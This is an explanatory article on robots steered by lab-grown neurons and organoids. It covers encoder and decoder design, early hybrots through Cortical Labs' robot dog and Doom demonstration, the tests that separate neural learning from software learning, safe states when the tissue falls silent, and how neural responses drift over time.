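# Controlling and Shutting Down Robots Driven by Living Neurons

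## What is a robot driven by living neurons?

A robot driven by living neurons takes some or all of its movement commands from nerve cells that researchers grow in a laboratory and keep alive outside any body. The cells sit on a grid of electrodes. Software turns the robot's sensor readings into small electrical pulses, the cells respond with electrical activity, and more software turns that activity into an instruction such as "turn left". Neurons that help determine a machine's behaviour in this way are called a *living controller*, as are neurons that steer a simulated body on a screen. A *software controller* is a program, hand-written or learned, that does the same job on ordinary electronics, and practically every robot at work today has one.

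Laboratories have been connecting neurons to machines since about 2000, at first mostly to study how networks of neurons learn. Commercial interest is newer and has a lot to do with energy. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, a survey of the field by Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues (2026), compares the 20 watts used by a human brain with the 29.6 megawatts used by the supercomputer El Capitan. The equipment that keeps cultured cells alive also uses energy, as New Atlas' *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* points out, so the comparison overstates how efficient cultured neurons are. So far the machines are laboratory demonstrations.

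Remote-controlled insects and brain implants fall outside the subject because the nervous system involved belongs to a whole animal or person. Muscle-powered robots also fall outside it. *Grainger Engineers Advance Field of Biohybrid Robotics* (Libman, 2025) describes one such robot, a crawler in which neurons make living muscle contract.

### Neurons in a dish

A neuron signals with a *spike*, a rapid change in the voltage across its outer membrane that lasts about a millisecond. The spike travels to the neuron's junctions with other cells, called synapses, where it makes each of those cells a little more or a little less likely to spike. Most neurons are silent most of the time. A single spike carries very little information for an engineer, so the software usually counts the spikes on each electrode within some fraction of a second.

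Neurons also fire when nothing stimulates them. In a dish, much of the population often fires together briefly and then falls quiet, which neuroscientists call a *network burst*. Software that counts spikes will also count those in a burst, regardless of what the robot's sensors detect. The robot may then move unless someone has accounted for bursts.

*Plasticity* is lasting change in the connections or responses of neurons. The neurons' own activity can cause it, including activity provoked by stimulation. In one well-studied form, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse tends to strengthen when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and to weaken when the order is reversed. Plasticity is why researchers hope to train cultures. It also makes stimulating a culture different from sending a query to a program, because the signals that carry information into the tissue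 also reshape it, as Schottlender and colleagues stress.

Most experiments use a flat *culture*. Researchers separate the cells of a piece of brain tissue, or grow neurons from stem cells, and let them settle in a thin layer, where they form new connections over the following weeks. For decades the cells came mainly from rats and mice, because obtaining them meant dissecting a brain. Human cultures became practical with induced pluripotent stem cells, which are ordinary adult cells that biologists have reprogrammed so that they can become almost any tissue.

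An *organoid* is the three-dimensional alternative, a small cluster of tissue grown from stem cells. The organoids relevant here resemble brain tissue. UC Santa Cruz (2026) describes organoids smaller than a peppercorn that can contain several million neurons. Those that a University of Bristol group used to classify Braille letters were, according to New Atlas, about a millimetre wide, with around 10,000 nerve and supporting cells. Brain organoids are simpler than their popular name, "mini-brains", suggests. Discover's *Meet The Scientists Connecting Lab-Grown “Mini Brains” to Robots* (2018) described them as basic versions of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They lack some of a brain's cell types, often have no blood vessels, and stop maturing at roughly the stage of a newborn.

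Whether the tissue is flat or round, it connects to the electronics through an *electrode array*, a grid of tiny contacts under or in the cells. The contacts pick up the voltage changes that nearby spikes cause, and they can also send pulses into the tissue. These arrays have few electrodes. Steve Potter's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which built one of the first of these robots, placed a few thousand rat neurons over 60 electrodes. The CL1, a commercial unit from the Melbourne company Cortical Labs, has 59. FinalSpark, which offers researchers access to living tissue over the internet, provides eight per organoid. Software therefore receives a coarse sample of the tissue's activity, and a pulse from one electrode can set off many cells at once.

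The tissue also constantly needs a steady temperature, nutrients, the right mix of gases and removal of waste, so it usually stays in an incubator or a life-support unit while the robot moves about somewhere else. Potter's neurons sat a few feet from their robot and were connected to it by a wireless link, as MIT Technology Review's *Rat-Brained Robot* (2002) reported. Cortical Labs keeps CL1 units in server racks, and users reach them over the internet, according to Arab News' *Australian researchers teach brain cells to play ‘Doom’*. Even with this care, current cultures live for a couple of months, or up to six months on the CL1, according to Schottlender and colleagues, although Georgia Tech announced up to two years for the sealed dishes that Potter had developed.

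### One turn of the loop

In a *closed loop*, what the tissue does changes what it receives next. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, a joint paper from Cortical Labs and Honda's European research institute, write the loop as a chain of functions. The notation is worth a minute, because it makes plain where the biology sits:

*u* = *e*(*x*),  *v* = *b*(*u*; θ),  *y* = *d*(*v*)

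Here *x* is the sensor reading. The *encoder*, *e*, turns it into a stimulation pattern *u*: a table with a row for each electrode and a column for each instant, holding a 1 wherever a pulse is due and a 0 everywhere else. The tissue, *b*, responds with *v*, the voltages at the electrodes over the next moments. The *decoder*, *d*, picks the spikes out of those voltages and converts them into *y*, the command. The symbol θ stands for everything in the tissue that affects its response, such as the strengths of its synapses. Nobody measures θ directly. It is a placeholder for the tissue's condition, and a further equation lets that condition move:

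θ(next) = *g*(*r*; θ)

In this equation, *r* is a feedback signal that depends on how well the task went. Zhou and colleagues add that θ also changes with the tissue's past activity, and even without input. They hold the encoder and decoder fixed while a culture learns, so that any adaptation has to happen in the tissue. A learned software controller also has a θ, its weights, but an engineer can read, copy and freeze them.

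A robot that Molokanova, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Non-genetic neuromodulation with graphene optoelectronic actuators*, built gives the symbols some content. It is a small four-legged machine that walks a course with upright obstacles. Its living controller consists of human brain organoids in contact with graphene, a form of carbon that converts light into an electrical effect strong enough to make neighbouring neurons fire. So the stimulation here is light, where most other machines use electrical pulses. One cycle runs like this:

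1. The robot's laser rangefinder detects an obstacle about 25 centimetres ahead, and the onboard computer sends an alert over Wi-Fi.
2. The alert starts a fixed programme of blue light, one 10-millisecond flash per second, onto the organoids. This is the encoder, and a very plain one.
3. The organoids fire faster.
4. The decoder counts a spike whenever the voltage passes three standard deviations above the background noise. It averages the firing rate over at least eight active electrodes and compares the result with the baseline.
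5. If the rate has at least doubled, the software sends the robot a command to perform an avoidance manoeuvre.
6. When the light stops, firing falls back to its baseline and the robot resumes walking forward, which brings new sensor readings and, sooner or later, another obstacle.

Only step 3 is biological. Ordinary software and electronics do everything else, including moving the legs. A software controller could do the organoids' part with a single rule that turns the robot whenever something is nearer than 25 centimetres.

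In the ten trials they report, Molokanova and colleagues fed the decoder recordings from organoids they had stimulated beforehand. The robot avoided the obstacle in all ten, and in none of ten further trials with recordings from organoids without graphene. This is a reasonable test of the decoder and the robot, and it confirms that the manoeuvre depended on a response to light in the data. It doesn't show how live tissue would perform over an afternoon of walking, when its responses might change from one obstacle to the next.

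Speed does not look like the obstacle. Molokanova and colleagues' system took no more than 50 milliseconds to detect the response and issue, send and execute the command. In 2002, Potter's complete loop already took less than a tenth of a second. A robot walking at half a metre per second covers less than five centimetres in that time.

Researchers use the word "feedback" for two different things. One is sensory feedback, which results from the robot's own movement. When the robot turns, its sensors register something new, and the next stimulus changes. The other is a training signal, which the software delivers after a good or bad result in the hope of changing the tissue. The obstacle-avoiding robot just described has sensory feedback but no training signal, so a closed loop does not by itself imply that anything is learning.

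### From a simulated animal to a robot dog

Schottlender and colleagues date the first prototype to 2000, when researchers connected neurons from a lamprey, an eel-like fish, to a mobile robot. Those neurons were removed from the animal with their connections intact. The line of machines with controllers grown in a dish began with a simulated animal, or "animat". DeMarse, Wagenaar and colleagues presented it at a conference in 2000, in *Neurally Controlled Computer-simulated Animals*, and described it at more length in *The Neurally Controlled Animat* (2001). They separated cortical cells from rats, grew them over 60 electrodes, and used the patterns of activity to move the animat through a virtual world. The animat's sensory input returned to the culture as patterns of pulses in under 100 milliseconds.

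The same group soon connected a culture to a Khepera, a commercial wheeled robot about the size of a coffee mug, and let the robot move around a circular pen (DeMarse, Wagenaar and Potter, 2002, *The Neurally-controlled Artificial Animal*). The robot's sensors measured its distance from eight infrared emitters around the edge, and the computer passed that information back to the cells. Potter called the machine a "hybrot", for hybrid robot. MIT Technology Review described its path as apparently chaotic. Potter told the magazine that some stimuli changed the cells for several days, and that the group was still looking for evidence of learning. The experiment showed that activity in a dish can move a real robot and that the robot's sensors can stimulate the dish in return, but it did not show the robot doing anything useful.

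In MEART, an art project by Bakkum and colleagues, spikes from rat neurons controlled a robotic arm that drew with ink markers at exhibitions. A camera filmed the drawing to produce the next round of stimulation. The group also compared the arm's movement with the movement they wanted and adjusted the training stimuli to match. The 2025 review *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces* reports that this made the arm draw in a desired direction. The software did much of the steering, since it chose the stimuli based on the target. *An Overview of In Vitro Biological Neural Networks for Robot Intelligence*, a 2023 review, describes how other groups in the same period had cultures keep a simulated aircraft level or, in Kevin Warwick's case, turn a wheeled robot away from obstacles.

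When Discover visited Alysson Muotri's laboratory at the University of California, San Diego, in 2018, the lab was linking an organoid to a four-legged, spider-like robot. Muotri's organoids had stopped maturing, and he suspected this was because they lacked input and output, which a robot could supply. He also worked on the 2025 graphene experiment.

The organoid robot that Tianjin University and the Southern University of Science and Technology announced in June 2024 is harder to assess, because the public saw no figures that year for a physical robot under an organoid's control. The announcement described MetaBOC, an open-source system that connects an organoid to an electrode chip and machine-learning software. Popular Science's *Lab-grown human brain tissue used to control robot* reported that, according to the researchers, the chip could direct robots to navigate and grip objects after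 training in simulation. The two-legged robot in the pictures, with a pink lump of tissue in its head, was a mock-up of what such machines might one day look like. The scientific paper that the article also mentions dealt with a medical question, the use of ultrasound to stimulate the growth of organoids.

Cortical Labs has a longer public record. Its cultures of human neurons had already played the video game Pong and, as Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reported, the much harder Doom. In October 2026 the company showed a robot dog. According to New Atlas, the frequency at which the cells fired directed the dog's movements in a small space. Infobae reports that the dog headed for a target on a simple map in a controlled setting. It also reports that the system sent the result of each movement back to the neurons and adjusted the next stimulation. Brett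 Kagan, the company's chief executive, called it a simple demonstration that progress in biological systems can carry over to the real world.

Pplware's *Cientistas criaram um cão robô controlado por células cerebrais humanas* explains that the neurons neither supply the robot dog's energy nor replace all of its control systems. The title of Nield's (2026) report, *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells*, wrongly suggests that they power the robot. Presumably the robot's own software keeps it upright and places its feet, while the neurons' firing rate selects where it goes. That would fit Kagan's remark to reporters that today's robots are good at physical control but still struggle with where and when to act.

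Neither New Atlas nor Infobae gives the size of the map, the number of runs, how often the robot dog reached its target or how the decoder turned a firing rate into a direction. Neither mentions an *ablation control*, a test that replaces the neurons' signals with noise, silence or scrambled data to see whether the behaviour depends on them. Both report more than 4,000 hours of interaction and about 1,300 stimulation settings, but those totals come from the study by Zhou and colleagues, which used an agent in a simulated grid-world and mentions robots only as a possible later use. Infobae says the network gradually finds patterns that steer the dog more precisely, but gives no published measurements of the dog to support this. The demonstration makes it believable that a living culture can pick a direction for a walking robot, but how reliably it does so and whether it improves are still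 unknown.

### Controlling it and stopping it

Asking whether such a robot is controllable may mean either of two things. In the exact sense used in control theory, a system is controllable if the available inputs can bring it from any state to any other in finite time. There is a standard test for linear systems, in which a present state *x* and an input *u* produce the next state *Ax* + *Bu*. If *n* numbers describe the state, the system is controllable exactly when the matrix [*B*, *AB*, *A*²*B*, …, *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*] has rank *n*. Roughly, *B* gives the directions in which the inputs can push the state directly, the powers of *A* give the directions in which the system's own dynamics carry those pushes, and together they must cover every direction in the state space.

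This standard is demanding for a culture. The state would include the voltage of every cell and the strength of every synapse, while the inputs are a few dozen electrodes. A single well-placed input can be enough to control a linear system, so having fewer inputs than neurons does not by itself rule out control. But neurons are not linear, nobody knows their *A* and *B*, and plasticity changes both while an experimenter tries to measure them.

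In the everyday sense, a thing is controllable if people can make it do what they intend. Schottlender and colleagues use the word this way when they credit denser and more precise electrode arrays with making cultures more controllable. This sense is much less demanding than the strict one. To make the graphene robot turn, light only has to double the average firing rate of the organoids, and a vast number of different firing patterns would work equally well. People can therefore steer the robot even when the tissue is nowhere near controllable in the strict sense. Tissue can also be controllable in the strict sense but not in the everyday one. A proof that some sequence of pulses would bring a culture into a chosen state is of little practical use if no one can work out the sequence before the state has changed again.

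"Stopping" the robot is similarly ambiguous, but more is at stake. A person can stop the robot by cutting power to its motors, applying the brakes or blocking the decoder's commands. The neurons, which may be in an incubator across the room or a server rack in another city, keep firing. A person can also stop the tissue, either by *silencing* it (preventing the neurons from firing without killing them) or by letting it die. The robot's behavior then depends entirely on how the decoder handles the absence of firing. The distinction hardly arises for a program on the robot's own computer, although the motors still need a sensible default for when commands stop.

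Engineers call that default a *safe state*, the condition a robot should reach when control fails, such as standing still with the brakes on. A robot may not reach it when its neurons fall silent. In the loop that Molokanova and colleagues describe, a raised firing rate means "avoid" and a baseline rate means "walk forward". They did not test what happens when the tissue falls silent, but under the decoder's rule a silent organoid would never trigger the avoidance manoeuvre, and the robot would keep walking towards the obstacle.

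## How much of the robot's behaviour do the neurons decide?

When a robot driven by living neurons turns the wrong way, the encoder may have failed to pass on what the sensor detected, the tissue may have produced a burst or nothing at all, or the decoder may have turned a good response into a bad command. An engineer can repair the encoder or decoder by reproducing the fault, changing the code and testing again. That doesn't work for the tissue, because nobody can read its condition or restore an earlier one. A fault in the tissue calls for monitoring, limits on what the robot may do, and a backup that can take over. A safety analysis therefore has to start with how much of the behaviour comes from each part.

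The neurons might do any of three things with the encoder's signal. They might *relay* it to the decoder more or less intact, *transform* it by combining inputs in a way that leaves less work for the decoder, or *adapt*, so that their responses come to suit the task better. Only adaptation amounts to learning by the neurons, and it is by far the hardest to demonstrate. Removing the neurons and watching the robot fail does not show how much they decide. Everything the decoder receives about the world comes through the tissue, so the robot would fail without it even if the neurons only passed the signal along, as a cable does.

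### From counting spikes to learned decoders

The simplest decoders apply a fixed rule written by a person. In the grid-world study by Zhou and colleagues, the software counts spikes in three regions of the electrode array, which stand for "move forward", "turn left" and "turn right". It compares each count with that region's spontaneous activity before the episode and carries out the action whose region is most active relative to that baseline. The decoder cannot learn, so any improvement must come from outside it. But a person still decided which region would stand for which action.

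A trained linear readout gives the software a little more to do. It multiplies each spike count by a weight and adds up the results:

*y* = *Ws*

Here *s* is the list of spike counts, *W* is a table of weights and *y* is the command. Engineers typically record the tissue's responses to many known inputs and choose the *W* that brings *y* closest to the commands they wanted. They call this *reservoir computing*. They train only the readout, *W*, and not the reservoir, which here is the tissue. A reservoir is a physical system with complicated dynamics, and it need not be alive. *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory* (Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi, 2024) mentions earlier reservoirs that used ripples in water to analyse images.

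Suppose a robot should turn when exactly one of two sensors, *a* and *b*, is active (each is 0 or 1). No weighted sum of *a* and *b* produces that rule. But if some neurons in the reservoir fire only when both sensors are active, their spikes supply a third quantity, *ab*, and the sum *a* + *b* − 2*ab* gives the right answer in all four cases. In this example, the neurons compute *ab* without learning anything. The engineers fitted the weights to the tissue's responses at the time of recording, so if those responses drift, the robot can behave wrongly even though nobody has changed the software.

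A decoder with hidden layers, which is itself a small neural network, is at the far end of the range. It can form combinations like *ab* by itself, so it needs only a signal from the tissue that identifies the stimulus. It could then work out the right action alone, and the neurons would only relay the signal. Many decoders also have bias terms, constants that the software adds whatever the neurons do, which let a decoder favour certain actions even when it receives no spikes.

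A learned encoder raises the same difficulty on the input side. It has direct access to the sensor data, so it could compute the right action itself and send that through the tissue as a code.

### Doom on 200,000 neurons

Cortical Labs' Doom demonstration of February 2026 used a learned encoder and a learned decoder, which is why people disagree about it. The body was a video game character, not a physical robot. *‘200,000 living human neurons’ on a microchip demonstrated playing Doom*, from Tom's Hardware, quotes Kagan as saying of the neurons in the company's video that "they are learning". Sean Cole, an independent researcher, built the working version with the company, and the documentation for his project, DOOM Neuron, describes the loop in detail.

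The game and the learning software run on an ordinary computer. The encoder is a neural network that receives the character's health, ammunition and position, along with the position, velocity and facing direction of up to five enemies. An optional image-processing network adds the screen image. For each of eight electrodes, the encoder sets a pulse frequency between 4 and 40 hertz and a current between 1 and 2.5 microamps. The CL1 delivers the pulses, counts the spikes in eight groups of electrodes and sends back eight numbers. It repeats this ten times a second by default.

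The decoder turns those eight numbers into scores for 54 actions, which are combinations of moving, turning and shooting. In the version that Cole says produced the footage, the decoder is a linear readout with its bias terms fixed at zero, so it has 54 × 8 = 432 weights, very few for game-playing software. The encoder has far more capacity to store a strategy.

Cole trained the software by reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely when good results follow them. Kills, armour pickups and survival earn reward. Training a network normally means calculating how a small change in each weight would alter the result, and nobody can carry that calculation through living tissue. DOOM Neuron gets round this by having the encoder pick its stimulation partly at random. If *p*(*u*|*x*) is the probability of choosing stimulation *u* in game situation *x*, and *A* measures how much better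 than expected things then went, the software shifts the encoder's weights in the direction

*A* ∇ log *p*(*u*|*x*)

The software makes stimulation that came before a good result more probable, without needing a model of what happened in the dish. By default it collects 2,048 steps, about three and a half minutes of play at ten steps a second, and then updates the encoder and decoder together. The cells also receive extra pulses after events such as a kill or an injury, which are meant to change the tissue as well. The encoder, the decoder and the cells can therefore all be learning in the same session, and you can't tell from a rising score which of them is responsible.

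In *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, an article for R&D World, Buntz (2026) doubted that the neurons were controlling the game. He quoted Cole's own note that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", the part of a network that selects actions. Buntz took this to mean that the software might be learning to bypass the cells. He also pointed out that the game "still plays" when zeros or random numbers replace the neurons' output. He concluded that it was unproven whether the neurons could ever select the actions "instead of just riding along".

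Cole's note is weaker evidence for this than it appears. It concerned an optional decoder with a hidden layer, which the project leaves switched off by default, and Cole added that the random spikes of the simulator he was testing with might have caused the effect. In reply to the general doubt, he reported that the system did not learn at all when zeros or random numbers replaced the spikes, and that reward still rose when he froze the encoder's weights. The first observation is compatible with what Buntz wrote, since a character can keep moving and shooting without improving.

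The test with zeros proves very little about the cells, because the result would have been the same with anything in the dish. A linear decoder without bias terms multiplies its weights by zero, so all 54 actions get the same score whatever the weights are, and the training rule has nothing to adjust. Random numbers make a better test. Because their average is above zero, they can stand in for a bias term, and the decoder might have learned a useful habit such as constantly turning and firing. Apparently it did not, which counts against the idea that the decoder was playing by itself.

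We can't learn much about the encoder from either test, though, because replacing the spikes blocks the encoder's signal along with anything the neurons add to it. Cole would have seen the same collapse if the encoder had computed when to turn left and the neurons had only passed on its signal.

Freezing the encoder does address this, at least for learning after the freeze. The documentation presents the continued improvement as proof that the neurons themselves learn, but it mentions freezing only the encoder. If the decoder kept training, it may simply have become better at reading responses the tissue already gave, which is reservoir computing. To attribute the improvement to the neurons, Cole would need to freeze both networks and repeat the test on several cultures. The documentation also gives no scores for these results.

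Scientific American adds that the hybrid system outperformed the learning algorithm on its own, but again gives no figures. That would suggest that the cells contribute something, though either learning or a useful transformation of the signal could explain the result. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Steve Furber, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, told New Scientist that scientists don't fully understand how the neurons play. On the public evidence, the neurons are a working part of the system, but it is still unclear whether they learned any of the skill. Alon Loeffler of Cortical Labs said in the video that they play like a beginner.

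### A gel that got better at Pong

Strong and colleagues at the University of Reading showed that even a simple material can improve at a game. They built a Pong player around a disc of polyacrylamide, a soft gel full of water and charged particles (ions). The ions gather fairly quickly in an electric field and take much longer to spread out again. In a preliminary test, the current through a sample climbed from 2.0 to 2.4 milliamps while a 20-volt field was on. It dropped when the field was turned off and returned straight to 2.4 when the field came back on. Strong told Physics World that each stimulation moves the ions less as they gather. The effect of a stimulation therefore depends on the ones before it, so the gel has a memory in this limited sense.

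For the game, the software divided the playing area into six regions and applied the field to the matching part of the gel as the ball passed through each one. Three sensors measured the current at positions representing the top, middle and bottom of the paddle's range. The software fitted a parabola through the three readings and put the paddle at its peak. The paddle covered a third of the wall, so a paddle moving at random would hit the ball about 33% of the time. There was no reward or punishment.

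Strong and colleagues pooled 21 runs and analysed the first 2,000 seconds, after which the gel was breaking down. The hit rate in the middle region rose from 50% to 60% over about 24 minutes. In the bottom region it rose from a low of 79% to 87%. The paddle rarely missed in the top region throughout, probably because of a bias in the apparatus. The average rally grew from 4.3 hits to 5.1. Late rallies were longer than early ones by a margin that chance would rarely produce (*p* = 0.00041).

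They also ran three controls. In one, a simulation based on the recorded data, they rearranged the sensor readings. In another they sent the ball's position to the wrong electrodes, and in the third they disconnected the stimulation. Rallies were far shorter in all three, and play did not improve significantly in any of them. With rearranged sensor readings it got worse over time, presumably because the paddle was following the wrong reading more and more precisely.

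The readout supplies the goal, which the gel itself lacks, by putting the paddle wherever the current is highest. That is where the ball has been most often. Even at the start of a run, the intact loop played much better than any of the controls, so most of the skill came from how the experimenters connected the gel to the game. The gel's memory added less than one hit per rally.

A neural culture may still do more than a gel. Neurons have forms of plasticity that a gel lacks, and Strong and colleagues left a comparison of how the two learn to later work. But a score that rises over time and a collapse when someone scrambles the connections, which people often offer as signs of learning, are not enough to show it, because an inanimate material produced both. DishBrain, the earlier Cortical Labs experiment that served as the model for this one, did give its neurons a training signal, and a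 claim that neurons learn from such a signal needs evidence that the signal makes a difference.

### Tests that separate neurons from software

Each control removes one rival explanation and leaves others standing, so a convincing claim needs several of them together.

| Test | What the experimenters do | What a loss of the behaviour rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Send the decoder zeros | The decoder's constants produce the behaviour | The encoder works out the action and the tissue relays it |
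| Noise | Send random spikes at realistic rates | Any lively input would do | The same |
| Replayed activity | Send a recording of real activity that has no link to the current situation | The tissue's natural rhythms are enough | The tissue responds to the stimulus without learning |
| Scrambled mapping | Shuffle which electrodes count towards which action | Only the total amount of activity matters | The material has a simple memory, like the gel |
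| Dish without cells | Keep the electrodes, fluid and stimulation but leave out the neurons | Pulses leak through the fluid and the software counts them as spikes | Living cells relay the signal without learning |

In the sixth test, frozen software, the experimenters instead fix the encoder and decoder and look for improvement that persists. No software could have learned that improvement during the test. The frozen encoder may still contain a strategy from earlier training, so the cleanest version uses an encoder and decoder never trained on the task. Zhou and colleagues did this in their grid-world and also ran four of the five tests in the table, all except silence.

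The details of a test can spoil it. Scrambling the electrodes proves nothing if the decoder keeps training, because it will learn the new arrangement. Noise that is much weaker or stronger than real activity may fail for that reason alone. After the gel, any claim about reward seems to need a seventh test, which delivers the same training pulses at moments unrelated to success or failure. If the score rises just as much, the cells did not learn from the reward.

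Some of these tests also serve as safety checks for a physical robot. A decoder receives zeros when a culture dies or a connector comes loose, and it may receive something like noise when an electrode fails. Engineers can run the silence and noise tests with the robot's wheels off the ground to see how it behaves in those conditions before they occur in use. Few such results have been published. Molokanova and colleagues' trials with recordings from organoids that lacked graphene come closest.

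## How far can the robot's behaviour be predicted?

A living controller's command at time *t* comes from three functions, one inside another:

*y*ₜ = *d*(*b*(*e*(*x*ₜ); θₜ))

The encoder *e* and the decoder *d* stay the same all day if nobody retrains them, but θ, the condition of the tissue *b*, keeps changing:

θₜ₊₁ = *g*(θₜ, *v*ₜ, *r*ₜ, εₜ)

Here *v* is the tissue's own activity, including any response to the last stimulus, and *r* is the training feedback, if there is any. ε stands for changes that happen without either, such as growth, ageing and chance.

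The same sensor reading can therefore lead to different commands at different times, even if the software has no bugs. Some parts of θ recover within seconds, such as the supply of neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries a signal across a synapse. Others, such as the pattern of connections, shift over hours or weeks. An engineer can allow for the quick changes by monitoring the culture's recent activity, but the slow changes make the previous day's calibration out of date.

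### Kevin Warwick's wall-avoiding robot

Few groups have counted how often a physical robot did what its designers expected. Warwick, Xydas and colleagues at the University of Reading did so in *Controlling a Mobile Robot with a Biological Brain* (2010). They connected cultures of about 100,000 rat neurons to a small wheeled robot, which drove straight ahead in a walled pen. When its sonar detected a wall less than about 30 centimetres ahead, the software sent a pulse to one electrode. The robot turned if a second electrode picked up a spike, whether or not a pulse had caused it.

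The group chose the two electrodes so that neurons near the second responded to more than 60% of the pulses from the first within 100 milliseconds, and to no more than 20% of the pulses from any other electrode. Each robot therefore started with one of the more dependable pathways in its culture.

Over more than 100 trials, 46% of the turns followed a detected wall, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The other 54% came from spontaneous activity. When a simple electronic circuit that responds to every pulse took the culture's place, 95% of the turns followed a wall. (The paper also lists the counts from a single run with the circuit, 41 turns of each kind. They do not fit the 95% and may be a misprint.)

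The 46% is a share of turns, so it doesn't measure how many walls the robot avoided. In one 140-second run that Warwick and colleagues present as typical, the culture responded to 67% of the pulses, so about one wall detection in three produced no turn. In the same run, 22 turns followed a wall and 16 did not, which is an unprompted turn roughly every nine seconds. An onlooker could have predicted that the robot would probably turn at a wall, but not when it would turn otherwise.

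The decoder caused some of this, because it needed only a single spike on a single electrode to issue a motor command. The graphene robot's decoder averages over several electrodes, so it would ignore a stray spike, though probably not a network burst. Warwick and colleagues suggest keeping an open mind when a culture departs from the ideal response, because so little is known about how neurons produce meaningful behaviour. That attitude is sensible in neuroscience, but it does little to help people near the robot predict what it will do.

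In *Modular Neuronal Assemblies Embodied in a Closed-Loop Environment*, Tessadori, Bisio and colleagues (2012) had rat neurons steer a simulated robot around obstacles. They remarked that leaving out the biology would easily give better and more reliable control. They also had two working physical robots but reported no experiments with them, partly because the lighting in the room affected the infrared sensors and they did not want to add another source of unpredictability. A robot controlled by software would have had the same problem with the lighting.

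### From one second to the next

Most measurements of how tissue varies come from cultures with no robot attached, so we can only infer what they imply for a robot. The best-understood cause of this variation is the network burst. Nieus, D’Andrea and colleagues (2018), in *State-dependent representation of stimulus-evoked activity in high-density recordings of neural cultures*, stimulated five cultures at eight sites, 60 times each. Pulses that arrived within about half a second of a spontaneous burst produced weaker and less spatially precise responses.

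They then measured how much an observer could learn from the response about which site they had stimulated. With eight equally frequent sites, identifying the site with certainty takes three bits. The network's total firing rate in the first 100 milliseconds carried 0.29 bits on average at any given moment. Adding the time since the last burst raised this to 0.44 bits, a gain of 51%, so a decoder that ignores the last burst loses useful information. None of the other measures they tried, such as the size of the last burst or the recent firing rate, improved on that gain. Total firing rate ignores where in the dish the spikes occur, so a decoder that reads electrodes separately can extract more information than this.

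A network's response to stimulation also depends in a fairly simple way on how long it has been inactive since its last burst. Weihberger, Okujeni and colleagues (2013), in *Quantitative examination of stimulus-response relations in cortical networks in vitro*, found that the length of the response near the stimulated site grows with this inactive time *t* as *A*(1 − e^(−α*t*)), while the delay before distant neurons join in shrinks as *B*e^(−β*t*) + *C*. They propose that a burst uses up neurotransmitter, which the synapses replenish during the quiet that follows. An earlier conference abstract by Weihberger, Lavi and colleagues (2011), *State-dependent modulation of stimulus-response relations in cortical networks in vitro*, adds that the delay recovers more slowly after a longer burst.

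Kumar, Wülfing and colleagues (2016), in *Autonomous Optimization of Targeted Stimulation of Neuronal Networks*, fitted a similar curve to the number of spikes that a pulse provoked in 20 networks, counting a culture at a particular age as one network:

*R*(*t*) = *A*(1 − e^(−λ*t*)) + *B*

On average *A* was 15.5 and *B* was 4, while λ ranged from 0.2 to 1.2 per second. With those averages and a λ of 0.5, a pulse half a second after a burst would provoke about 7 spikes, and the same pulse five seconds after a burst would provoke about 18. If the decoder turned the robot at 12 spikes, the robot would turn after the later pulse but drive on after the earlier one, even with the wall in the same place. The threshold would not suit every dish either, since *A* had a standard deviation of 9.3.

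Software can allow for variation that follows a rule. Kumar and colleagues let a learning program choose how long to wait after each burst before stimulating the network. If it waited too briefly, the response was weak, and if it waited too long, the next burst began before the stimulus. After training, bursts interrupted a smaller share of the attempts in 94% of sessions. The best delay differed between networks, at about 1.5 seconds in one and 2.5 seconds in another. Such delays are a drawback in a moving robot, which at half a metre per second would cover more than a metre in 2.5 seconds.

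A model neuron gives the clearest example of how much timing can matter. In *Real-time closed-loop protocol to assess neural variability in temporal coding*, Ayala, Lareo and colleagues (2026) stimulated an electronic circuit that imitates one neuron, with a little added noise. When software triggered each pulse after detecting a particular pattern of spikes, 97% of the pulses produced the intended short burst. When the pulses were delivered at the same clock times in a fresh run, regardless of what the circuit was doing, only 38% did. Real tissue has far more activity than one circuit, and the electrodes can't reach most of it.

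Some variation would remain even if the software allowed for every burst. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) compares repeated trials on single human neurons. Spike counts differed by 11% to 47% between trials on the same cell, depending on which of three classes of inhibitory neuron it belonged to, and by around 100% between different cells of one class. How reliably neurons respond also depends on the strength of the stimulus. In the example cultures in *Investigating the reliability of the evoked response in human iPSCs-derived neuronal networks*, bursts lined up with the pulses from 2 volts upwards in a purely excitatory network. In a network that also contained inhibitory neurons, it took 3 volts for them to line up almost reliably.

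### From one day to the next

Activity moves to other parts of the dish over hours. In *Dynamic sampling of non-stationary spontaneous activity in dissociated neuronal networks*, Takehana, Akita and Takahashi (2026) made nine 34-hour recordings of unstimulated rat cultures and ranked 529 neighbouring electrodes by the number of spikes each picked up. By the end, 47.8% of the original top 100 electrodes had dropped out of the top 100, a little more than half the roughly 81% expected from a random reordering. Software that kept recording from the original 100 electrodes ended up capturing a noticeably smaller share of the available spikes than software that kept choosing new ones.

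A readout trained to decode a culture's activity on one day can be less accurate the next. In *From Neural Activity to Computation*, Iannello, Ciampi and colleagues (2025) stimulated three cultures with ten patterns shaped like the digits on an electronic clock, and trained a linear readout to identify the digit from the spikes. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. When they trained and tested the readout on the same day, it was right 74%, 72% and 69% of the time on three successive days. When they kept the readout from the first day, its accuracy fell to 46% on the second day and 37% on the third.

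The cultures distinguished the digits almost as well on day three as on day one, but the pattern of spikes for each digit had changed, so the old weights no longer fitted. This failure is awkward in a robot because the tissue looks healthy and responsive while most of the commands are wrong. Iannello and colleagues also built an artificial reservoir of 4,096 simulated units, with added noise modelled on the culture's spontaneous activity. It scored about as well as the living cultures. Its connections would be the same two days later, so it did not need retesting.

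The loss can begin within hours. In *Computing with Living Neurons* (2026), classification accuracy also declined after training. With extra stimulation to keep the culture's spontaneous bursts in step with the inputs, accuracy stayed above 60% for about six hours, roughly 3.5 times as long as without it.

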